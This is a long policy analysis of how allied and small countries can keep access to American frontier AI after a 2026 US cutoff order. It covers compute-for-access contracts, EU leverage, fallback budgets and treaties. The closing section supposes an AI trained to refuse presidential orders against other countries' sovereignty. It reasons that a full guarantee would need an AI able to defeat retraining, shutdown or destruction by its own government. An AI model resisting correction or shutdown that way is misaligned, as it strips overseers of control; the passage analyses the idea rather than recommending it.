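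A halt would also hurt other allies before it hurt American AI companies. ASML's best machines go mainly to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and much of the Korean memory goes to Taiwan, where TSMC combines it with Nvidia's processors. The United States could also retaliate within the same supply chain, because ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of its machines, in San Diego, and American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

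Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) therefore argues that allies should not use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Leicht is more willing to use them. In an earlier essay, he advises countries to trade such bottlenecks for access soon, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

An ally's position in the supply chain can help it gain access even if it makes no threat. American officials already know that a Dutch company makes the lithography machines, so a Dutch minister asking for access to a model doesn't need to mention it.

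### What would a compute-for-access deal contain?

Data centres may be easier to trade because American developers are short of computing power to run their models. In a compute-for-access deal, a country hosts data centres for an American firm in return for assured use of the firm's models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get access on the same terms as the American market. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country with slow permits or a crowded grid has less to offer.

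A contract might look like this:

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Hosting | The country provides a site, permits and a grid connection for one gigawatt by a fixed date. The company or its cloud partner pays for the buildings and chips. |
| Market parity | Local customers get each new model on the same day as American customers, with the same prices and usage limits. |
| Reserved capacity | A fixed share of the computing serves local customers, even when demand is high elsewhere. |
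| Freedom to switch | The data centre can also run other developers' models. |
| Restricted models | Banks, power companies and agencies that meet agreed security standards qualify for models that are not on general sale. |
| American intervention | The company gives as much notice as the law allows, applies for an exemption and keeps older models running. If it still can't deliver, the country may use the computing for other models. |

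Leicht proposed the exchange of hosting for parity. The clauses on capacity and switching respond to two risks he describes in another essay. A supplier might raise prices once customers depend on it, or throttle their supply because it can use the same chips more profitably elsewhere. The right to take over the computing goes further than his proposal, and companies would resist it.

Leicht's figures for an allied project imply that a gigawatt of recent chips provides as much computing power as about 1.4 million H100s, or roughly 80% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the same gigawatt would equal about 13% of OpenAI's total by the end of 2027, which supports Leicht's advice to make deals early.

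A promise of equal treatment with American customers would not have helped anyone get Fable back in June 2026. Leicht pointed out while the model was off that American customers had lost it too, so Anthropic would not have broken such a promise. The promise would matter more if developers became able to check nationality and cut off only foreigners.

Equal access is also much easier to promise for products on general sale than for restricted ones. Leicht expects that companies hoping to join a programme like Project Glasswing would have to meet American standards on security and on ties to China. His interviewer cited a Wired report that one reason for the June order was Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to South Korea's SK Telecom, which officials alleged had Chinese ties. Equal access for governments would be harder still to promise. Under President Trump's order of 2 June, the US government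 would preview new models before any "trusted partner" gets them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

No contract can require an American company to break American law, so the clause on intervention can only make a cutoff more expensive. At the $40 billion per gigawatt mentioned earlier, spread over five years, an idle one-gigawatt data centre loses about $670 million in value a month. If the host country could suspend the data centre's operation during a cutoff, an 18-day cutoff order would cost the owner about $400 million. Washington might call this expropriation and block the next shipment of chips, so a host would probably use the clause only in a long dispute.

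Leicht favors contracting with firms instead of the US government partly because of this cost. Companies with billions invested abroad would have their own reasons to lobby for an exemption, and Nvidia or Microsoft may have more influence in Washington than Denmark does. A government can also attach unrelated demands to a deal long after signing it, as happened to Britain.

Lobbying by AI companies is still a weak guarantee of access. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours in June despite its large foreign revenue. A data centre in an allied country gives the company another reason to argue with its own government, but it may prefer to stay on good terms.

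### What do existing agreements promise?

When Leicht gave the interview in June, no country had a deal that guaranteed access in this way. He said that in its deal the UAE struggled even to get permission to import chips, and that the negotiations over a large data centre in Norway took place before access became an urgent question.

Britain has the closest thing to a model agreement between allies. The British and US governments signed the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* on 18 September 2025. On AI, they intend to build infrastructure, run joint research programmes, help researchers get access to computing, and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. The memorandum does not promise British customers access to any American model.

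Even if it did, the memorandum would be hard to enforce, because it creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can end it, with 180 days' notice if they can't agree on a date. It also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, the Economic Prosperity Deal, which isn't legally binding either, according to the terms published by the White House (2025).

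The technology deal's link to trade disrupted it within three months. In December 2025 the United States paused the deal because officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). Neither the tax nor the food standards affected whether Britain was a safe place for AI.

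The memorandum also supports cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, partly to help them better understand the most advanced models. A year later, the White House asked companies to withhold such models from AISI. The White House did not have to give 180 days' notice because it had never promised access.

Agreements with companies have been no firmer so far. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and mostly lists things the two sides may explore, such as OpenAI's participation in zones for new data centres. OpenAI later shelved its main British data-centre project. Anthropic's agreement with Australia isn't legally binding either, as a critic complained in AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia*. Leicht's preferred approach of contracting with firms would therefore require binding contracts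 with payments and penalties.

The newest American offer is a set of ready-made AI packages for foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to combine hardware, data services, models, security and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups had submitted 78 proposals by July and that the Commerce Department picked the first 33 packages on 16 November. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI.) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for individual deals.

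The benefits go to the sellers, whose packages are promoted by American diplomats and who get priority in export-control reviews and referrals for financing. But selection does not guarantee an export licence, according to the call for proposals, and buyers get no right to continued service. The packages can't include open-weight models from Chinese developers. A buyer could still run such a model separately, and would be wise to, because the package offers no protection from a cutoff.

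Washington has also kept itself free to limit partners' access. According to Lawfare, the White House's science office has not guaranteed partners uninterrupted access to the most advanced American AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again when it lifted its controls on Fable.

### How much is the European market worth?

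Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU. These powers add to the document requests and fines described earlier. For Anthropic, the maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would have been about $140 million in 2025.

The European Commission's powers to ban AI models were designed to keep unsafe models off the market, so they are poorly suited to securing access. If the US government withheld a model from Europe, a European ban on that model would change nothing. The Commission could threaten to restrict the developer's other products, but it would need a legal reason connected to safety, and carrying out the threat would hurt European customers.

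The developers' losses would also be limited. If countries other than the United States and China buy Anthropic's products in proportion to the size of their economies, about a tenth of the company's revenue comes from the EU. While computing capacity is scarce, Anthropic could sell some of what Europeans had been using to other customers. European sales will give the EU more influence if capacity becomes plentiful and developers have to compete harder for customers.

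The EU has broader leverage in its anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a decision by the EU or a member state. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on intellectual property. A qualified majority of member states has to agree that coercion has taken place, so no single government can veto the finding.

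The June order would probably not have qualified, because Washington wasn't demanding anything from Europe. The instrument is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then take about two more to decide. By the time the EU could have responded to the June order, Fable would have been available again for five months.

It fits American threats over European technology rules much better. In late June, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on any country that taxes digital services (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital platforms. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation, promised a "substantial" tariff and said the fines on American companies would be entirely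 reversed (Superville and Binkley 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act could well provoke the same response. The EU trades enough with the United States to retaliate in kind, which Canada could not easily do when it dropped its digital tax. But German carmakers would pay much of the cost of a dispute over AI and would lobby Brussels to settle it.

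### Could an ally threaten to turn to China?

A more drastic proposal is for allies to make their alignment with the United States conditional on access. The reasoning is that Washington needs its allies to stay ahead of China, but has little reason to share its best AI if they will support it anyway. Under this proposal, allies would be ready to switch sides if the United States refused them access and China offered it. They would then stop sending chips and equipment to American companies and end their military and diplomatic support for the United States.

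In Nash's terms, this would greatly worsen the American fallback. But carrying out the threat would hurt the ally more than a cutoff would, and American officials can work that out, so they have reason to doubt the threat. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a one-year cutoff cost a country with good alternatives about 0.9% of a year's income. Suppose Japan would lose American protection by switching sides, and a war would cost it 60% of a year's income. If the switch raised the chance of war by just two percentage points a year, it would cost Japan an average of 1.2% of its income every year.

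China also has little to offer in return. Anyone can already download its best open-weight models without changing alliances, and it has too few AI chips for its own developers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be turning to the country they most want protection from, or to North Korea's main partner. European countries would be turning to a country that supports Russia's war economy.

Preparing to switch could even reduce an ally's access, since American officials check for ties to China before sharing restricted models. Washington may also try to formally stop allies from joining rival initiatives. More than 20 countries and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones.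 Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. Brookings notes that the letter never mentions China, though its apparent target was a Chinese-led AI organisation.

A threat to buy less American AI is more believable than a threat to break with Washington. A German company can use Chinese open-weight models for routine work and buy less from OpenAI without Germany leaving NATO. India could go further because it has no American alliance to lose, though its border dispute with China limits how much it would want to depend on Beijing. American firms would lose some sales, and Washington would see that restricting access helps China.

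### Should allies integrate with the United States or pool their own capacity?

Leicht favours deep integration, in which the United States would supply the models and allies would supply things that AI makes more valuable, such as chipmaking equipment, factories and facilities for testing new medicines. Each side would then lose a lot by breaking with the other. He wants to try this before allies attempt to build a frontier model of their own, but would change his mind if Washington blocked deals that trade computing capacity for access to models, or stopped chips from reaching allied data centres.

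Brookings prefers "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, but each controls how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology. They would also keep buying American products and using Chinese model weights where this is safe.

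Brookings's most useful idea is to use public purchasing as well as subsidies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Committing 1% of that to allied AI products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the total public funding offered for the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Japan and South Korea could open their public contracts to European companies in return. After the June cutoff, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called for Europe to pool computing with countries such as Canada and Singapore, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

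But pooled capacity will take years. The Japanese company Noetra, which Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans a general model for around 2028 and a model for robots for around 2030. Noetra's computers will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington will have influence over this project too. Leicht also warns that governments tend to protect national champions by pushing businesses and officials to use inferior products.

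*An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes the same bargain from the seller's side. It calls for the United States to become the world's default AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. It recommends using diplomacy and public financing to win over treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. Leicht, one of its authors, believes both sides can gain if the contracts are good enough.

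Their interests still conflict over timing. Washington gains if allies adopt American technology before they have a good alternative, but an ally should want to improve its alternatives before it signs a deal. That doesn't require Brookings's whole programme, since storing open weights and keeping software able to switch models cost far less than a new data centre. Leicht recommends similar precautions, and suggests that European allies might jointly keep a developer such as Mistral as a reserve.

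The larger choice depends on what a country can offer. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can gain from integration because they are hard to replace. Norway and Canada can offer electricity for data centres, while Italy's influence will come mostly through the EU. India can offer a large market and sites for data centres, but may have to accept stricter security conditions than an ally would. Britain has less bargaining power than its friendship with Washington suggests. Its electricity is expensive, it no longer has a say in EU market rules, and the White House showed in September that it was willing to do without AISI's testing for a while.

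## What can smaller and poorer countries do?

Countries like Nepal make nothing that chip companies can't get elsewhere, their markets are too small to matter to American developers, and they can't afford to train frontier models. A single leading training run, at about $1 billion, would cost around 2.5% of Nepal's annual national income.

The Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped set up at the United Nations in 1992, has 108 members, according to the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) from IMDA, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* lists what such states tend to be short of: funding, domestic customers, data and skilled staff. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed one with dedicated national computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does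 it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

Small states also differ widely in wealth. Singapore and Liberia have similar populations, but Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and Liberia is one of the poorest.

### Which strategies suit a small state?

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) describes four strategies for countries that can't match the United States or China. It came out before the June order.

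- Specialise. A country puts its money into one or two parts of the AI supply chain until others can't easily do without it, as the Netherlands has with lithography.
- Align. It commits to American or Chinese technology in return for access, lower costs and security.
- Share. It pools money, computing and purchasing with similar countries.
- Hedge. It mixes suppliers from several countries and builds its own capacity only where it most needs independence.

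Specialising takes years and requires a good guess about what will be scarce in the 2030s. A country can also lose its speciality through the sale of a single company. Chatham House gives the example of Britain, which let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Cheap electricity and cold climates are easier to offer, but developers can find them in many places.

Aligning makes most sense for a country with a serious enemy and few engineers. Estonia, a NATO member on Russia's border, had good reason to rely on American technology long before AI mattered, though the June order cut off NATO members too. Chatham House recommends getting the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend them. Nepal would have much less to bargain with than the UAE did, and aligning might lose it access to the rival power's technology.

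Sharing works best among countries that trust one another and face the same threats. It spreads the cost of buildings, engineers and testing. It is less useful as insurance, because insurance pools depend on members having losses at different times, and an American order could affect every member at once.

Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise to make American, Chinese and domestic systems work together. Hedging can also make all the suppliers suspicious. Brookings notes that Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica and also joined China's new AI cooperation organisation. The draft State Department letter rules out this kind of double membership.

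Most small states should probably hedge by keeping an account with a second supplier and storing an open-weight model, both of which cost little, and join their neighbours in paying for the machines to run the model. A small adversary of the United States, such as Cuba, has fewer options because it can't lawfully buy American models or advanced chips.

### What does each measure cost?

The figures below for domestic inference, data rules, language models, and testing and staff come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who present them as orders of magnitude. The other figures are even rougher estimates.

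| Measure | Cost in dollars | Main harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Loss of access |
| Stored copies of open weights | Tens of thousands | Loss of access |
| Contracts with notice and exit terms | Legal fees | Sudden changes by a supplier |
| Software that can switch models | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Loss of access, coercion, high prices |
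| Data rules and the legal power to audit | Modest | Surveillance |
| Fine-tuned models for local languages | Single-digit millions per model | Economic loss |
| Testing and trained staff | Tens of millions a year | Accidents, hidden flaws, poor purchases |
| Basic cyber defence | Tens of millions a year | Misuse by criminals and hostile states |

Storing a model is the cheapest step, since even the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 fit on a few ordinary disks. A government should check that the licence allows the intended use, keep copies in two places, and store the software needed to run the model.

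Running a large open model is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. They put the price for large clusters at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, not including the building, backup power and engineers. A smaller open model can run on a single server and is good enough for translation or sorting letters.

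Washington can also make new chips harder to buy. Since 19 November 2026, sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil has required an American licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government cited the risk that buyers would divert chips to other countries. Qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt, and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that this could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand. The rule therefore pushes a Thai ministry towards renting from an American company, the arrangement that leaves it most exposed to an American order. A country that wants its own machines has a reason to buy them, and some spares, before the US adds it to the list.

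### Making it possible to leave

A ministry can have a good fallback and still be unable to switch to it. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large amounts of data, replacing login and monitoring systems, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. Tran calls the practical alternatives that remain after an institution has committed to a technology "retained option value".

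Much of this work is cheaper to do at the start. Developers can put a small program, often called a gateway, between the ministry's software and the model to translate each request into the format the chosen model requires. To change models, an engineer then changes one setting instead of rewriting 40 applications. The ministry should also keep the examples it used for fine-tuning. If it loses the supplier of a closed model, it loses the fine-tuned version too, but it can use the examples to train a replacement.

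Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries with frontier developers, plus an open-weight model run domestically and regular practice at switching. Renting the same model from two cloud companies wouldn't have helped in June, because customers of the big cloud platforms lost Anthropic's models at the same time as everyone else. In a presidential memorandum that month, the US government gave its own national security agencies similar advice, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

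Contracts can include a notice period, help with moving data, and a promise to keep an old model running for some months after its replacement arrives. These terms can't override an American legal order, so they mainly protect against a supplier's own decisions, such as raising prices or retiring a model. A small customer will usually get the standard contract, but ten small countries buying together might get better terms.

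### Languages, testing and security

Fine-tuning an existing model for a neglected language gives a country more for its money than most other options. In 2022 the computer scientist David Adelani and colleagues collected news translations in 16 African languages. They found that the most effective approach was to fine-tune a large pre-trained model on a small amount of good translation. A university department can produce the few thousand sentences this often takes.

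Testing AI systems before rollout prevents expensive mistakes. France's state digital agency developed Albert, an assistant for public service centres. It still gave unreliable answers during the pilot, and the government decided not to roll it out in its original form, according to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*. A poor country can't afford its own version of Britain's AISI, but it can pay a few people to try each new model on real letters, forms and medical notes in its own languages.

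Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, shows how much damage weak security can allow. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into its finance ministry and other agencies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. A second group then attacked the public health service. These attacks came before criminals had capable AI agents. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a poor country almost certainly gets more protection from spending on basic security than from spending on training models.

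### A country of five million loses its model tonight

Suppose a country of five million people has $100 million a year to spend on everything in the table above. Its ministries, hospitals, banks and utilities send two million requests a day to an American model, which stops responding at ten o'clock tonight. All figures in this example are invented unless stated otherwise.

Officials should already have decided what has to continue. Lee (2026), in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, suggests mapping which critical services depend on which models, and giving each one a fallback model and a human to turn to. The list might look like this:

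| Service | How soon it must work again | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch, hospital prescriptions | At once | Staff, using procedures that never needed the model |
| Monitoring of banks and the power grid | Within an hour | Large open model at home |
| Benefits, tax and border cases | Next morning | Large open model at home |
| Translation and questions from the public | Next morning | Small open model at home |
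| School tutoring, drafting reports, most programming | Can wait | Another foreign supplier, if one is available |

The services that can't wait account for 600,000 of the two million requests. If 15% of these arrive in the busiest hour, the fallback must handle 25 requests a second. With answers averaging 500 word fragments, it must produce 12,500 fragments a second. If each chip can produce 200 a second, the country needs 63 chips, or about one group of the size Moonshot recommends. This is a cautious estimate, since a well-tuned system could produce several times more per chip.

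In practice, a country needs more than one group of 64 chips. Security agents that read network records all day need a second group, and a third should be in another city in case of fire or flood. A fourth could run smaller models for translation and simple questions. The 256 chips would cost about $26 million, assuming $50,000 each and doubling that to cover buildings, networks and backup power. That is $6.4 million a year if they last four years. Sixty engineers at $100,000 each add $6 million a year and electricity adds about $0.6 million, for a total of $13 million.

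| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Basic cyber defence for hospitals, utilities and ministries | 35 |
| Testing and training staff | 20 |
| Domestic inference | 13 |
| Gateways and practice at switching | 12 |
| Subscriptions to foreign models | 12 |
| Local-language models | 4 |
| Reserve for emergencies | 4 |

A government should stop adding to its spending on one area of AI, such as chips, when the next million would do more good in another. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model national AI spending with diminishing returns. Spending *x* on one area achieves a share 1 − e^(−*ax*) of what is possible there, where *a* is higher in a country that uses money well. If *a* is 0.05 for each million dollars, $13 million achieves 48% and $26 million achieves 73%, so the second $13 million adds about half as much as the first. In the model, data and computing are also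 more valuable together, and the same is surely true of computing and engineers.

The machines shouldn't sit idle until a crisis. Ministries can use them every day for confidential documents, which keeps the documents away from foreign companies and shows whether the fallback works.

The country still loses a lot tonight. More than two-thirds of its official requests must wait or go elsewhere. The fallback model is months behind, so staff must check its work more carefully. Programs bought from foreign companies may have the American model built in, and only their makers can replace it.

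Households and private businesses aren't covered either. If they send 12 million requests a day, serving them would take about 1,280 chips, 20 times as many as the essential services need. Those chips would cost around $32 million a year, excluding staff and electricity, which is nearly as much as the whole budget for basic security. Most people would do better to switch to another foreign service.

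$100 million is about 0.1% of Costa Rica's yearly income but about 2% of Liberia's, and roughly a tenth of the Liberian government's budget, so Liberia can't afford this plan. With $5 million a year, it could run a mid-sized open model for the central bank, the health ministry and the electricity company on two servers with eight chips each. At the same prices, the servers would cost $1.6 million, or $0.4 million a year, leaving most of the money for backups, security fixes and engineers.

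Very small countries gain the most from sharing chips. A country of 500,000 people would need only about six chips for its essential requests, but the largest open models need 64 to run well. Ten such countries could share one group of 64, even if they all lost access at the same time.

### What have small countries achieved?

Singapore has gone furthest in hedging. Its civil servants use an assistant called Pair Chat, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GovInsider reports that the government controls where the data goes and can swap the model without rebuilding the product. The June order covered only newer models, so it didn't test this ability.

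Singapore has changed suppliers elsewhere, though. It switched the base of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen (Ho's *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (2026)). The technology company NCS says local organisations are also adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and can run in-house (Computer Weekly's *NCS*). Five days after the June order, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, advised countries to choose AI for what it can do rather than where it comes from (AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026)). Hedging hasn't kept Singapore out of American disputes. Singapore was one of the five countries in November's chip rule, and Teo responded by seeking "trusted access" (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026)).

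Estonia's most useful experience dates from 2017, before today's AI, when researchers found a flaw in a foreign-made chip used in about 760,000 Estonian identity cards. People needed the cards to sign contracts and use public services online. The government suspended the affected certificates that November, but holders could update their cards over the internet because the chip also supported a second encryption method. People who used the mobile phone version of the ID weren't affected. Estonia could switch within weeks because it already had alternatives in place.

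Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in Luxembourg, under a treaty that protects them much like an embassy. A small country could store model weights abroad in the same way. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, says Estonia's reputation for digital government and the NATO cyber defence centre it hosts also give it influence over how others use AI. Estonia does have this influence, but it is hard to measure.

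Kenya has tried to use its geothermal energy to power computing. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment that included a data centre in Olkaria. They planned to start with 100 megawatts and perhaps expand to a gigawatt, about two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this approach still leaves Kenya dependent on foreign platforms and hardware.

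Kenya could ask for one percent of the first 100 megawatts, which would be more useful than the building itself. That would power at least 550 chips, about twice as many as the fallback in the example above. If the government owned those chips and ran open models on them, the models would keep working during a cutoff.

Latin America's best-known joint effort is Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026 with partners across the region, on a reported budget of about $550,000. The partners contributed regional text that foreign developers had neglected, and the model is open for others to adapt. The project suggests that sharing data is affordable. It is weaker evidence that a region can replace American models, because it builds on Meta's Llama and is far behind the frontier. A school or library might find it useful, but a bank facing a cyberattack would need a stronger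 model.

### Does a cheap fallback leave defenders behind?

Attackers can ignore export controls, while a law-abiding hospital may have to wait for permission to use the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that a lasting gap between attackers' and defenders' models would add to the advantages attackers already have. They say a fallback model that trails the frontier would give defenders a minimum level of capability, but not parity.

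Singapore's digital ministry has given the clearest answer. In July a member of parliament asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier models and, if not, how large a lag would be acceptable. The ministry replied that frontier access helps with specific uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand, and that capable models are already available for most work in industry, government and research (MDDI, 2026). It promised to keep several suppliers but didn't say how large a lag it would accept.

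This is persuasive for tax letters and hospital notes, but less so for security, which the ministry names as an exception. Even in security, much of the work doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski mention sorting through records of network activity, deciding which fixes to install first and reviewing code. Defenders can also get good tools for free. The finalists in an American government competition that ended in August 2025 built systems that find and repair flaws by themselves, and released them as open source.

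Access to frontier models matters more to a country once it has done basic security work. If a hospital network has 100 known but unfixed flaws and ten unknown ones that only a frontier model would find, fixing 90 of the known flaws leaves 20, while using a frontier model to find and fix the ten unknown ones leaves 100. But once the network has fixed those 90, the unknown flaws are half of what remains. Singapore therefore has more reason than Liberia to want the best model, and Liberia will have more reason as its security improves.

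A country without the best model can still ask its developer to share what the model finds. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that Singapore and several other countries have approached frontier developers about greater transparency and early warning of AI-related threats. Warnings are much easier for a developer to provide than access, and they don't require a small country to secure a dangerous model. But they won't cover software used only in Liberia, for example, unless someone with a strong model agrees to examine it, so it would also be worth asking for a regional security centre that could do this for its members.

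## Could international agreements protect countries without frontier AI?

A contract with Anthropic can't override an order from the US government, but a treaty could commit the US government not to give such an order. Treaties could protect dependent countries by guaranteeing access to American models, restricting what the leading country does with its AI, or limiting how capable anyone's AI becomes. No such treaty exists, and the agreements governments have signed so far are much weaker.

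### What have governments agreed?

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the first day, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

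In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promised to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". The signatories will also publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which should help a regulator in Kenya that can't test frontier models itself. But they set no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. They want AI to be "widely available to all", yet none of them promised to keep a service running.

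Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed a more ambitious statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, the UAE, Germany and Canada signed, but the United States and China did not.

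On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include common approaches to testing and help for countries that can't afford to implement the safeguards. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the work will fall to a successor. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global control of AI. Bessent's presence in Paris may mean that Washington is now more open to cooperation, but it has not committed to anything.

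At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She agreed and said this had to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is a different protection from guaranteed access, and a small state could write it into its own law without waiting for the UN. A kill switch would help if an AI agent attacked a Barbadian bank from an account in Barbados, but not if the attack came from abroad.

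Dependent countries have also written domestic rules. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, across four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires a developer to have its model evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find.

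These rules leave much of the burden on local users of AI, such as banks and hospitals, because national regulators already supervise them. A common testing requirement across the twenty countries would also reach developers, who would find it harder to ignore than twenty separate ones. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps at home before they agree on international prohibitions.

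### A guarantee of access

A treaty on access could be fairly short. The United States would give 90 days' notice before restricting a model that customers in member countries already use. In an emergency it could restrict the model immediately, but hospitals, banks, power companies and others defending essential services would keep their access.

With 90 days' notice, a country could switch to Chinese models before a cutoff began. In the earlier example of a one-year cutoff, this would reduce the loss from about 0.9% of a year's income to 0.5%. But preparing in advance would save nearly as much, and wouldn't require Washington's agreement. The exemption for essential services is therefore more valuable than the notice, since the best American models are still better than any open-weight model at finding security flaws.

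Compliance would be fairly easy to check. Customers would notice within minutes if a model stopped answering, and inspectors could detect an unannounced drop in quality by sending the same test questions from Japan and the United States. Equal access to restricted models such as Mythos would be harder to enforce, because a developer can always find a reason to keep a bank on the waiting list.

The weak point of such agreements is enforcement. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave for the June order. World Trade Organization rules have such an exception, and in December 2022 a WTO panel ruled that it did not justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington rejected the ruling and appealed to a body that had no judges, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A treaty would also need a two-thirds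 vote in the US Senate, and a later president could withdraw from it.

Allies might do better to ask the US to change its export rules. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has had a licence exception for some hacking tools that defenders also need, with favourable treatment for banks, insurers and hospitals in many countries. A similar exception for frontier models would give a Japanese hospital a legal basis for continued access, and it would not need a Senate vote. The department could still cancel the exception, but it would at least have to decide to cut off hospitals, whereas in June it cut off all users alike.

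A treaty open to every country on the same terms would help Nepal most, because Nepal could never negotiate those terms alone. In practice, the US government would choose the members. It would certainly exclude Iran, and it might exclude India or ask it for stricter security.

### Training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty

Guaranteed access would not stop a far more powerful United States from using its AI against other countries. One proposal, aimed mainly at democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, is for middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for access. If the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, they would demand that any American AI far beyond human ability be designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

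Under such an agreement, the United States could still defend itself and become as rich as it liked. It would give up only the ability to take over other countries, which it arguably doesn't need. In return, other countries would cooperate with it economically and have less reason to attack its data centres.

Such a promise is hard to make believable. Suppose that ten years after signing, a US president orders the AI to help seize Greenland, and it refuses. The president could have engineers retrain it, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Congress could change the law, and the armed forces could destroy the data centres the AI runs on. If any of these would work, Denmark still depends on American restraint. A full guarantee would require an AI that could defeat every such attempt, and so would permanently give it more military and political power than the US government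 has.

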